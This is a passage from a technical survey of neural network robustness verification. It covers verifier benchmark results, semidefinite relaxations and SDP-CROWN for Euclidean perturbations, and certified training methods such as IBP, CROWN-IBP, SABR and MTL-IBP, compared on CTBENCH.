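| Image classifiers with short time limits | 28 | 180 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet images | 23 | 200 | 100 s |
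| Networks from certified training | 22 | 60 | 360 s |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 9 | 45 | 480 s |
| Object detection | 6 | 72 | 300 s |

Parameter count does not explain these failures. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these allow changes to only a single pixel. The image transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their benchmark includes only instances that a CROWN-like method could not verify and for which PGD found no counterexample, so the share of failures would be lower on ordinary test images.

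The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because it contains almost no instances with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and decided only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances. Its transformer result therefore needs independent confirmation. That result also reduced α,β-CROWN's ranking points for this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

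The traffic-sign networks are difficult for a different reason. Most of their weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so the activation function jumps between these values instead of bending. The tools found up to 36 counterexamples but proved no properties.

The benchmark from certified training contains networks trained to be easy to certify. To build it, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In total, 2,994 runs timed out, including 14% of those on the network with the most timeouts. He then chose 18 of the 60 competition instances from the timeouts, so the set is much harder than the average property of these networks. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

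## Perturbations measured by Euclidean distance

So far, the inputs of the small network have ranged over a square. If they range over a ball instead, the Euclidean distance limits the total size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A distance of 32/255 allows one value to change by 32 of the 255 brightness levels, or all of them to change by about 0.6 levels each. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *SDP-CROWN* that Euclidean balls are the usual model for semantic changes to an image, which researchers produce by slightly altering the internal variables of an image generator.

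Back-substitution can handle a ball, because its last step minimises a linear function over S and the dual norm gives that minimum exactly. In practice, though, its bounds are often far looser for balls than for boxes.

### Why boxes suit balls badly

The looseness comes from the hidden bounds, which limit each pre-activation separately and so describe a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius r in n dimensions has corners at a distance of r√n from the centre, which is about 55r for 3,072 dimensions. The bounding lines for the neurons must also be valid at these corners, although no input produces them.

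Suppose that the inputs of the small network satisfy x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The range of z1 and z2 is then [−√2, √2], so intervals bound s by 2√2, or about 2.83. (If we first replaced the disc with the square around it, they would give 4, as before.) The chord for each neuron is z/2 + √2/2, and back-substitution gives

s ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + √2 = x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41.

The disc lies inside the square, so |z1| + |z2| is still at most 2 and the joint constraint from the square, s ≤ x1 + 1, still holds. The true maximum of s is therefore 2 again, at (1, 0).

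All three bounds grow in proportion to the radius of the disc. Intervals therefore prove that s stays below 2.5 for radii up to 0.88, and back-substitution proves it for radii up to 1.03. The limit actually holds up to 1.25. As on the square, tuning the slopes α doesn't help.

The loss is modest with two neurons but grows with the width of the layer. If the pre-activations of 100 neurons can be any point in a ball of radius 1 around 0, the true maximum of the sum of their activations is √100 = 10. Intervals give 100, and back-substitution gives 55, of which 50 comes from the intercepts of the chords.

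### ReLU as a quadratic equation

Semidefinite programming avoids this loss by working with squares and products of the variables, which can describe a ball directly. It starts from an exact way to write x = ReLU(z):

- x(x − z) = 0
- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z

The equation requires x to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities then select the larger. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used this form to derive a relaxation for networks of any depth.

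For the small network, we put all the variables into one vector, w = (1, x1, x2, a1, a2), and form the 5 by 5 matrix P = wwᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of w. The conditions on the network are linear in the entries of P:

- a1² = a1·x1 + a1·x2 and a2² = a2·x1 − a2·x2, from the quadratic equations
- a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ x1 + x2, a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ x1 − x2
- x1² + x2² ≤ 1, from the disc

If S is a box, the last condition becomes one inequality per input, such as x1² ≤ (l + u)x1 − lu, which follows from (x1 − l)(x1 − u) ≤ 0.

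The difficulty is now the requirement that P = wwᵀ for some vector w. A matrix whose first entry is 1 has this form exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Positive semidefinite means that P is symmetric and yᵀPy ≥ 0 for every vector y. Matrices with this property form a convex set, but matrices of rank one do not, so the relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the rest. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that general solvers can handle.

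To see what this relaxation allows, we can use the fact that every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. The relaxation in effect replaces each number with a vector. Let E be the unit vector that stands for the number 1, and let Z1 and A1 stand for z1 and a1. The value of z1 is then the dot product of Z1 and E. The quadratic equation requires A1 to be perpendicular to A1 − Z1, so A1 lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to Z1. The centre of this sphere is Z1/2 and its radius is half the length of Z1, which gives

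a1 ≤ z1/2 + ‖Z1‖/2.

The same holds for a2. On the disc, ‖Z1‖² + ‖Z2‖² is at most 2, so ‖Z1‖ + ‖Z2‖ is at most 2. Adding the two inequalities gives s ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the relaxation is exact.

It also helps on the original square. There, ‖Z1‖² + ‖Z2‖² can be as large as 4, and the same steps give s ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This proves that s stays below 2.5, whereas the linear program with triangles only gives a bound of 3. Raghunathan and colleagues use these two neurons to show that their relaxation can be tighter because the linear program limits a1 and a2 independently once the input is fixed, while the matrix condition limits them jointly.

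For a single neuron, however, the semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle. With hidden bounds of −0.5 and 2, it allows an activation of 0.5 at z = 0, while the triangle's chord allows only 0.4. Some later versions therefore add the chord as an inequality.

Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that the advantage grows with the size of the layer. Their example network has n inputs in [−1, 1] and n neurons with random weights of 1 or −1, and it outputs the sum of the activations. The linear program's upper bound is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times n√n.

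### The cost of the matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks with 1,000 test images, using boxes with ε = 0.1. The table shows the share of images that each method failed to certify. No method could get this share below the attack's success rate.

| Training | Attack succeeds | Semidefinite program | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
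| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| On PGD-attacked images | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The last network has three hidden layers, and both programs took its hidden bounds from interval arithmetic. Tighter bounds would have helped the linear program, so the gap between 18% and 100% overstates the difference between the two relaxations. The semidefinite program also needs hidden bounds, and it failed on more than 90% of the images without the later-layer constraints that use them.

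The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5 minutes. For the network with three hidden layers, w has 1,135 entries, so P has about 1.3 million entries. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues estimate a practical limit of about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

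*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) describes a version that can reduce the computation by using a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and that gives the same bound as the single large matrix. It also cites a proof that semidefinite relaxations can be exact for one hidden layer but become loose for several. To reduce this looseness, the paper adds linear constraints and splits the problem into cases, which can in principle make the bound exact. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) also proves that splitting the input set tightens the semidefinite relaxation. Neither approach makes the semidefinite programs small enough for large image classifiers.

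### SDP-CROWN: a better constant for the same lines

SDP-CROWN applies the semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time and solves it with a formula, so the rest of back-substitution can stay the same.

Suppose the backward pass reaches a layer with coefficients v on the activations. Back-substitution replaces v·ReLU(z) with a linear lower bound v′·z + h, where v′ is v multiplied by the slopes and h combines the intercepts. This bound holds on the whole box defined by the hidden bounds. If we also know that z lies in a ball with centre q and radius r, we can keep v′ and look for a larger h that is valid on the ball.

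The best h is the minimum of v·ReLU(z) − v′·z over the ball. This problem isn't convex, but its semidefinite relaxation is unusually simple. The ball limits only a sum of squares, so no condition contains the product of two different neurons, and the large matrix splits into one 3 by 3 matrix per neuron. The dual problem then reduces to a formula with a single multiplier λ, which must be positive:

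h = −½ [λ(r² − ‖q‖²) + ‖t‖²/λ],

where each entry of t is the smallest of vi − v′i − λqi, v′i + λqi and 0.

We can check this formula without semidefinite programming. For any z in the ball, ‖z − q‖² − r² is at most 0, so adding λ/2 times it to v·ReLU(z) − v′·z never raises the value. The new expression is a sum of one function per neuron, each a parabola on either side of 0. Minimising each function over all real numbers gives the formula. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can improve λ together with the slopes α. For a layer of n neurons, a full semidefinite relaxation has about n² unknowns, while SDP-CROWN adds one.

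When the centre is 0, the best λ gives h = −r‖t‖, where ‖t‖ is the Euclidean length of t. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid for the same slopes. The chords on the surrounding box instead give −r times the sum of the absolute values of t's entries, which can be up to √n times as far below 0.

For the upper bound on s, we minimise −a1 − a2. Both entries of v are −1, both entries of v′ are −½, and the ball has centre 0 and radius √2. Both entries of t are then −½, so h = −√2 · √½ = −1. This gives s ≤ x1 + 1, which is the exact bound on the disc, whereas the chords gave s ≤ x1 + √2. In the example with 100 neurons, the intercepts shrink from 50 to 5 and the bound falls from 55 to the true value of 10.

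For deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs a ball around the pre-activations of every layer. The simplest rule multiplies the radius at each layer by the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the radius stays valid. The centre is the network's own pre-activation at the original input. (The published formula for the centre multiplies the input by the weight matrices alone, which is correct only if no ReLU changes it along the way.)

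### Results on networks trained for small spectral norms

Chiu and colleagues compared the method with other verifiers on nine networks, using 200 test images for each. They retrained all nine to keep the product of the spectral norms small, because the rule for the radius depends on it. This product is also a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. Multiplying it by the distance and comparing the result with the margin at the original input gives a very simple certificate. The table gives the certified accuracy on four of the networks. The ceiling is the share of images on which a PGD attack failed.

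| Network and distance | Ceiling | Spectral norms alone | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 29% | 1.5% | 38% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 17% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5% | 39% | 7.5% | 20% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 63.5% |

The last network, with 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons including its inputs, is too large for an ordinary semidefinite program. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, α-CROWN took 47, and BICCOS, which adds splitting and cuts, took 282. Multiplying spectral norms took about a second and still certified far more images than BICCOS.

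This is partly because the training makes spectral norms informative, which favours both SDP-CROWN and the simple product over verifiers that don't use these norms. The networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones. The fully connected MNIST network classifies only 79% of the images correctly.

That network is also an exception to the general pattern, because BICCOS certified more images on it than SDP-CROWN did, although it took 198 seconds per image instead of 2.5. A full semidefinite program reached 53%, almost the ceiling, in about 0.3 hours per image, so SDP-CROWN gives up much of the tightness of the original relaxation. The 53% figure needs some caution, because the 2026 paper on the affine-image method reports a ceiling of only 50.5% for this network at the same distance. Either the two papers used different images, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

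### Geometric loss and functional loss

Networks without this special training are much harder for SDP-CROWN. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues traced the problem to two kinds of looseness. Geometric loss arises when a method replaces the true set of pre-activations with a larger set, such as a box or a ball. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is not the best one for the set the method uses.

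With its best lines, α-CROWN's bound on a single layer is exact over the box, so any looseness comes from the box being larger than the ball. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set than the box, but it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, and these are not always the best slopes for a ball.

The two-layer version of the small network, y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d), shows the effect of inherited slopes. For inputs in the unit disc, the true maximum of y is 2√2, or about 2.83, and back-substitution gives 3.24. Since s is never negative, its neuron is always on and back-substitution gives it a slope of 1. If we keep that slope, even the best possible constants lower the bound only to 2.94. But the pair (s, d) lies in a disc of radius 2, so we can also give both neurons a slope of ½:

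y ≤ (s + d)/2 + √2 = a1 + √2 ≤ 2√2.

This is exact. The affine-image method therefore treats the slopes as free variables and optimises them together with the constants.

Geometric loss in SDP-CROWN comes from the shape of its sets. An affine map turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be much too wide in directions where the true set is narrow.

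For example, suppose the hidden layer of the small network contains two more neurons, both equal to x1 + x2, which don't contribute to s. The four pre-activations form a flat ellipse in four dimensions, but the ball around it extends equally in every direction. Its radius is √6 instead of √2. The constant in the bound on s rises from 1 to 1.73, which is worse than the 1.41 from the chords, although s hasn't changed. Intersecting the ball with the box of hidden bounds would lower the constant only to 1.41.

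### Keeping the affine image

The 2026 method keeps the exact relation z = Wx + b between the ball of inputs and the pre-activations. Where SDP-CROWN has one multiplier for a whole layer, this method gives each neuron its own multiplier λj, which cannot be negative. It needs a number σ for which

λ1(z1 − q1)² + … + λn(zn − qn)² ≤ σε²

for every input within ε of the original one. Apart from this sum, the derivation of the constant is the same as before. In the example with the two extra neurons, we can set their multipliers to 0. What remains is z1² + z2² ≤ 2, and the constant returns to 1.

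Let D be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and let M = WᵀDW. The sum above equals uᵀMu, where u is the change to the input, so a valid σ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of M. Equivalently, σI − M must be positive semidefinite. For a CIFAR-10 image, M is 3,072 by 3,072, and enforcing this condition exactly at every step of the optimisation would take far too long.

SDP-CROWN in effect avoids the matrix by using the squared spectral norm of W times the largest multiplier, which ignores the directions in W. The affine-image method uses diagonal dominance instead. For each row i of M, it computes

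Mii + the sum of (kj/ki)|Mij| over all j other than i,

where k contains any positive numbers. The largest of these results is never below the largest eigenvalue of M, by a theorem of Gershgorin, so it is a valid σ. The numbers in k can make a large difference. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), equal numbers give σ = 3, while k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.618 give 2.618, which is the largest eigenvalue. The optimisation therefore adjusts k as well. The price of this shortcut is the absolute values, since entries of opposite sign can no longer cancel.

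The calculation is much shorter for convolutional layers, because two inputs have a non-zero entry in M only if some position of the filter covers both. With a 4 by 4 pixel filter and three colour channels, each row of M has at most 7 · 7 · 3 = 147 non-zero entries. A graphics processor can compute these entries without storing the full matrix.

The backward pass doesn't change, because every layer still has a linear bound. The method's bounds can therefore replace those in a branch-and-bound search, with extra multipliers for the split conditions, as in β-CROWN. To save time, Chiu and colleagues compute the multipliers for the affine image once, before the first split, and then keep them fixed.

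They also extend the formula to other distances, including boxes. On the original square, the formula gives s ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41, the same bound as the full semidefinite relaxation, so it proves the limit of 2.5 without a solver. Their experiments cover only Euclidean distance, so they don't show how well the formula works for other distances on trained networks. The method supports only ReLU.

### Results without special training

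The 2026 experiments include five networks trained without a limit on their spectral norms. The product of each network's norms is between 325 and 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the nine earlier networks, so multiplying the norms certifies nothing. The table shows certified accuracy, again on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Network and distance | Ceiling | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
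|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, attacked images, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

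On CNN-A-Adv, α-CROWN averaged 2.5 seconds per image, SDP-CROWN 8, the affine-image method 25, and its branch-and-bound version 49. BICCOS, which had a 150-second limit, took 123 seconds and certified about a third as many images as the affine-image method did without splitting. Tighter bounds therefore helped more here than a longer search with looser ones. These times are not comparable with those from the 2025 experiments, which used older graphics processors.

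The best result on CNN-A-Adv leaves 14.5% of the images undecided. Some of these may have counterexamples that the attack missed. For the two MNIST networks, 11.5% and 2% of the images remain undecided.

The gains are much smaller on the nine networks with small spectral norms. Without splitting, the new method improves on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 4 percentage points on eight of them and by 11.5 on the fully connected MNIST network. Chiu and colleagues didn't use the affine image on these networks because the ball was already nearly tight, so the gains come from the free slopes. With branch and bound, the method comes within two percentage points of the ceiling on all nine.

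On the other five networks, they applied the affine image only to the first layer, where the ball of inputs is known exactly, and still used the looser sets for later layers. These networks are small, each with two convolutional layers followed by one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain in a deeper network without special training.

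## Training networks whose bounds are tight

The methods so far try to tighten the bounds of a network with fixed weights. Certified training instead computes bounds on the outputs over each training example's perturbation set and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

### A loss for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the network scores the correct class well above its rivals. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy. If g1, g2, … are the margins between the correct class and each rival, it equals

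ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ¹ + e⁻ᵍ² + …).

Ideally, we would minimise the largest loss over S, but computing it is as hard as exact certification. Because the loss falls whenever a margin rises, replacing each margin with a lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss for every input in S. Gowal and colleagues obtain the lower bounds from intervals, which amounts to giving the correct class the lowest score in its interval and every rival the highest score in its own. If the resulting loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, every lower bound is positive and the example is already certified.

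Suppose the small network has two classes with scores s + 1 and d, and the first class is correct. At the input (0, 0), the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Earlier, separate intervals gave this margin a lower bound of −1, which makes the worst-case loss 1.31. Merging the last layer with the margin gave the exact minimum of 1, which lowers the worst-case loss to 0.31, the same as the loss at the input.

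Training on this loss tightens the intervals because their width depends on the weights. For example, let z1 = x1 + c·x2 and z2 = x1 − c·x2, where c is a weight between 0 and 1 (so far it was 1). The true maximum of s is 2 for every such c, but the interval bound is 2 + 2c. Gradient descent on the bound therefore lowers c, and at c = 0 the interval is exact. But d ranges over [−2c, 2c], so at c = 0 it is 0 everywhere and the network's output no longer depends on x2. Certified training can lose accuracy in the same way, by removing weights that the classifier needs.

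### Schedules for ε and the mixture of losses

Random initial weights give extremely wide intervals, so early in training the worst-case loss mostly measures interval width. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training on this loss alone often diverges. Gowal and colleagues use two schedules to avoid this.

The first starts with ε = 0 and slowly raises it. At ε = 0 the worst-case scores are the actual scores, so training begins as ordinary training, and the weights can adapt while the intervals are still narrow. This schedule was necessary in their experiments. The final training ε may exceed the test ε. For example, their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained up to ε = 0.4.

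The second schedule mixes the two losses:

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½. Keeping some of the ordinary loss gives higher accuracy on unchanged inputs.

The original schedule for ε took hundreds of passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 by scaling the initial weights so that intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. They also added a penalty that controls which neurons are on or off, and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Most later methods use all three techniques.

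### Early results and CROWN-IBP

In 2018, interval training gave better certificates than methods with much tighter relaxations. The table shows the certified error.

| Dataset and ε | Earlier result quoted for comparison | IBP, 2018 | CROWN-IBP, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 66.94% |

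The gain in the last row is smaller than it looks, because Gowal and colleagues also list an earlier error of 73.33%, although for a slightly smaller ε of 7.65/255. They used an exact solver for their own networks, whereas most of the earlier figures came from looser bounds.

The solver often added little on networks trained with intervals. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, and the solver lowered it to 8.05%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where intervals alone gave a certified error of 55.88%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It classified 15.96% of the unchanged images correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.13%.

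CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tightens the bounds during training with the shortcut described earlier. It computes the hidden bounds with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final backward pass, which starts from the margins. With ten classes, this pass carries only nine rows of coefficients back through the network, but the computation still grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues later removed this dependence by bounding the loss directly instead of each margin. CROWN-IBP also uses a weight β to shift training from its tighter bounds to plain interval bounds as ε rises. The tighter bounds therefore help most at the beginning, when intervals are loosest.

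Interval training adapts a network specifically to interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues certified interval-trained networks with three methods, each using its own bounds. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the method of Wong and Kolter. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 73.34%, 82.68% and 91.44%, in the same order. Tang's networks without negative weights showed the same reversal of the usual ranking, in which intervals give the weakest results.

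### Tighter relaxations often train worse networks

A relaxation that certifies more images on a fixed network is often worse to train with. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They trained networks with five relaxations on four datasets and certified each one with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives the certified accuracy for four of the six combinations of network and dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The tightness scores come from the ordinarily trained MNIST network described earlier.

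| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval hidden bounds | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

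Here ε is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN with interval hidden bounds reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

The optimiser must be at least partly responsible. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so with the weights that are best for intervals, it certifies every image that intervals certify, and perhaps more. With its own best weights, hBox therefore cannot do worse than intervals. It did worse in all six combinations, so gradient descent must have found poorer weights for it.

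Zhang and colleagues earlier suggested that linear relaxations constrain the weights too much. When they trained a small MNIST network with the method of Wong and colleagues, the size of the weights in one layer stayed flat, then began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This evidence comes from a single network, and the shrinking weights could be a symptom of poor optimisation rather than its cause.

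### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by two properties of a relaxation. The first is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights never makes the bounds jump. CROWN's relaxation is not continuous because it switches between two lower lines for the ReLU. Take the output ReLU(z) + 1, where z = x + w, the input x is in [−1, 1], and the weight w is between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for every w. If w is zero or negative, CROWN chooses the line 0 and the bound is exact. If w is positive, CROWN chooses the line z and the bound is w, so it drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises just above zero. The gradient on one side of this jump gives no information about the bound on the other side.

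hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always 0. While they are unstable, hBox bounds each activation by 0 and 1 + w, so its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, and the bound jumps to 0. Intervals have no such jumps. Nor does Fast-Lin, because its slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0, and 0 as u approaches 0, which matches the equations for stable neurons.

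The second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. Suppose we shift the first layer's weights by δ times a fixed direction. Interval bounds are then piecewise linear in δ, so their sensitivity is 1. The chord's slope is a ratio of two expressions in δ. Adding many such ratios over a common denominator gives polynomials of high degree, and each further layer multiplies the degree. For Fast-Lin and CROWN, the degree can be as high as

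2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is 18 million. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The formula is only an upper limit, though, and does not show how irregular the bounds are on a real network.

Each relaxation except intervals has at least one unfavourable property. hBox is discontinuous, Fast-Lin is sensitive, and both versions of CROWN are discontinuous and sensitive. This fits the success of intervals but does not explain how the other relaxations rank. CROWN with interval hidden bounds has both problems, yet it beat Fast-Lin in every column of the table and hBox in all but one.

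The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened each interval before every ReLU, either by a constant ω on both sides or by an amount that never exceeds ω but jumps as the weights change. The versions with jumps are therefore always at least as tight as the constant version. With ω = 1 on the convolutional MNIST network, constant widening gave an average certified accuracy of 80.0%, the version with the fewest jumps gave 81.8%, and the version with the most gave 57.0%. Many jumps clearly harm training, but the extra tightness can outweigh the harm from a few.

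Researchers have also tried to repair the relaxations. For example, always using z as CROWN's lower line for unstable neurons stops the line from switching, but introduces a new jump where a neuron turns off permanently. Removing that jump as well makes the bounds much looser. None of the modified relaxations produced better networks in training than intervals did.

Later work has followed up the explanation by trying to make the loss smoother. One example is *Gaussian loss smoothing enables certified training with tight convex relaxations* by Balauca and colleagues, which De Palma (2026) cites in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Averaging the loss over nearby weights should help if jumps and local optima are the problem. But in *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) still describe intervals as the most effective relaxation for training.

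### Training with bounds that are too small

Interval training makes bounds tight by restricting the weights heavily, which reduces accuracy. PGD training, which uses attacked images, leaves the network accurate but nearly impossible to certify. Several methods since 2022 aim for a loss between the two. Their training bounds are not sound, because they may be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the certificates, which a sound branch-and-bound verifier computes after training.

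SABR computes intervals on a small part of S. It first runs a PGD attack and places a box of radius λε around the result, moving the box inwards if necessary to keep it within S. It then applies the interval loss to this box. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it also shrinks the intervals after each ReLU.

In the small network, an attack meant to raise s may end at (1, 1). The small box then has its centre at (1 − λ, 1 − λ), and the interval bound on s is 2 + 2λ. With λ = 0.1 the bound is 2.2, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the full interval bound of 4. But an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) can't move, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero. The small box around that point gives an upper bound of 0, well below the true maximum.

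TAPS divides the network instead of the input set. It computes intervals through the first part, then attacks the second part within the box of activations those intervals define. The intervals overestimate the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP simply mixes two losses:

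(1 − τ) · (loss under attack) + τ · (interval loss)

The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so for every training example some τ between 0 and 1 gives exactly that loss. But the right τ differs between examples and changes during training, while the method uses the same τ for all examples. A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss.

De Palma calls the losses of SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP "expressive", meaning that one parameter moves them continuously from pure attack training to pure interval training. The best setting depends on the perturbation size ε. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with local tightness, the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius. At the smaller ε on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser intervals consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger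 ε, the relationship was unclear. So when perturbations are small, forcing intervals to be tight lowers the accuracy that a stronger verifier can certify.

Certified training also makes the verifier's search easier by reducing the number of unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated this number by sampling 50 perturbations per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as an advanced form of training on attacked images.

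### Results on a common benchmark

Comparisons between these methods were unreliable for years because researchers used different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. CTBENCH runs them all with the same code and tunes each one. It also corrects batch normalisation errors in earlier implementations. The networks use CNN7, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as seven convolutional and linear layers, with batch normalisation and ReLU after all but the last. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unchanged images, then the certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

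| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% / not given | 91.27% / not given | 47.96% / not given |
| On PGD-attacked images | 88.67% / about 0% | 78.71% / about 0% | 46.78% / about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
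| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy in all three columns, but its advantage over plain intervals varies greatly. At ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy is about 8 percentage points higher and its ordinary accuracy about 11 points higher. At 8/255, its ordinary accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher. CROWN-IBP certifies more images than plain intervals at the two smaller values of ε and fewer at 8/255, so tighter bounds do not always harm training.

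The values of "about 0%" come from ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested 500 images for each of his networks trained on attacked images and certified 1.2% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% for TinyImageNet. His training included a penalty on large weights, so the networks are not identical, but the TinyImageNet result suggests that ten images were too few.

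Different training methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that 452 of 10,000 test images had no certificate under any of six methods. They would expect no such images if the methods failed independently.

### One network or a range of trade-offs

A single pair of ordinary and certified accuracies can be misleading, because every method can trade one for the other. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% ordinary and 63.24% certified accuracy, while CTBENCH reported lower ordinary accuracy (78.82%) but higher certified accuracy (64.41%).

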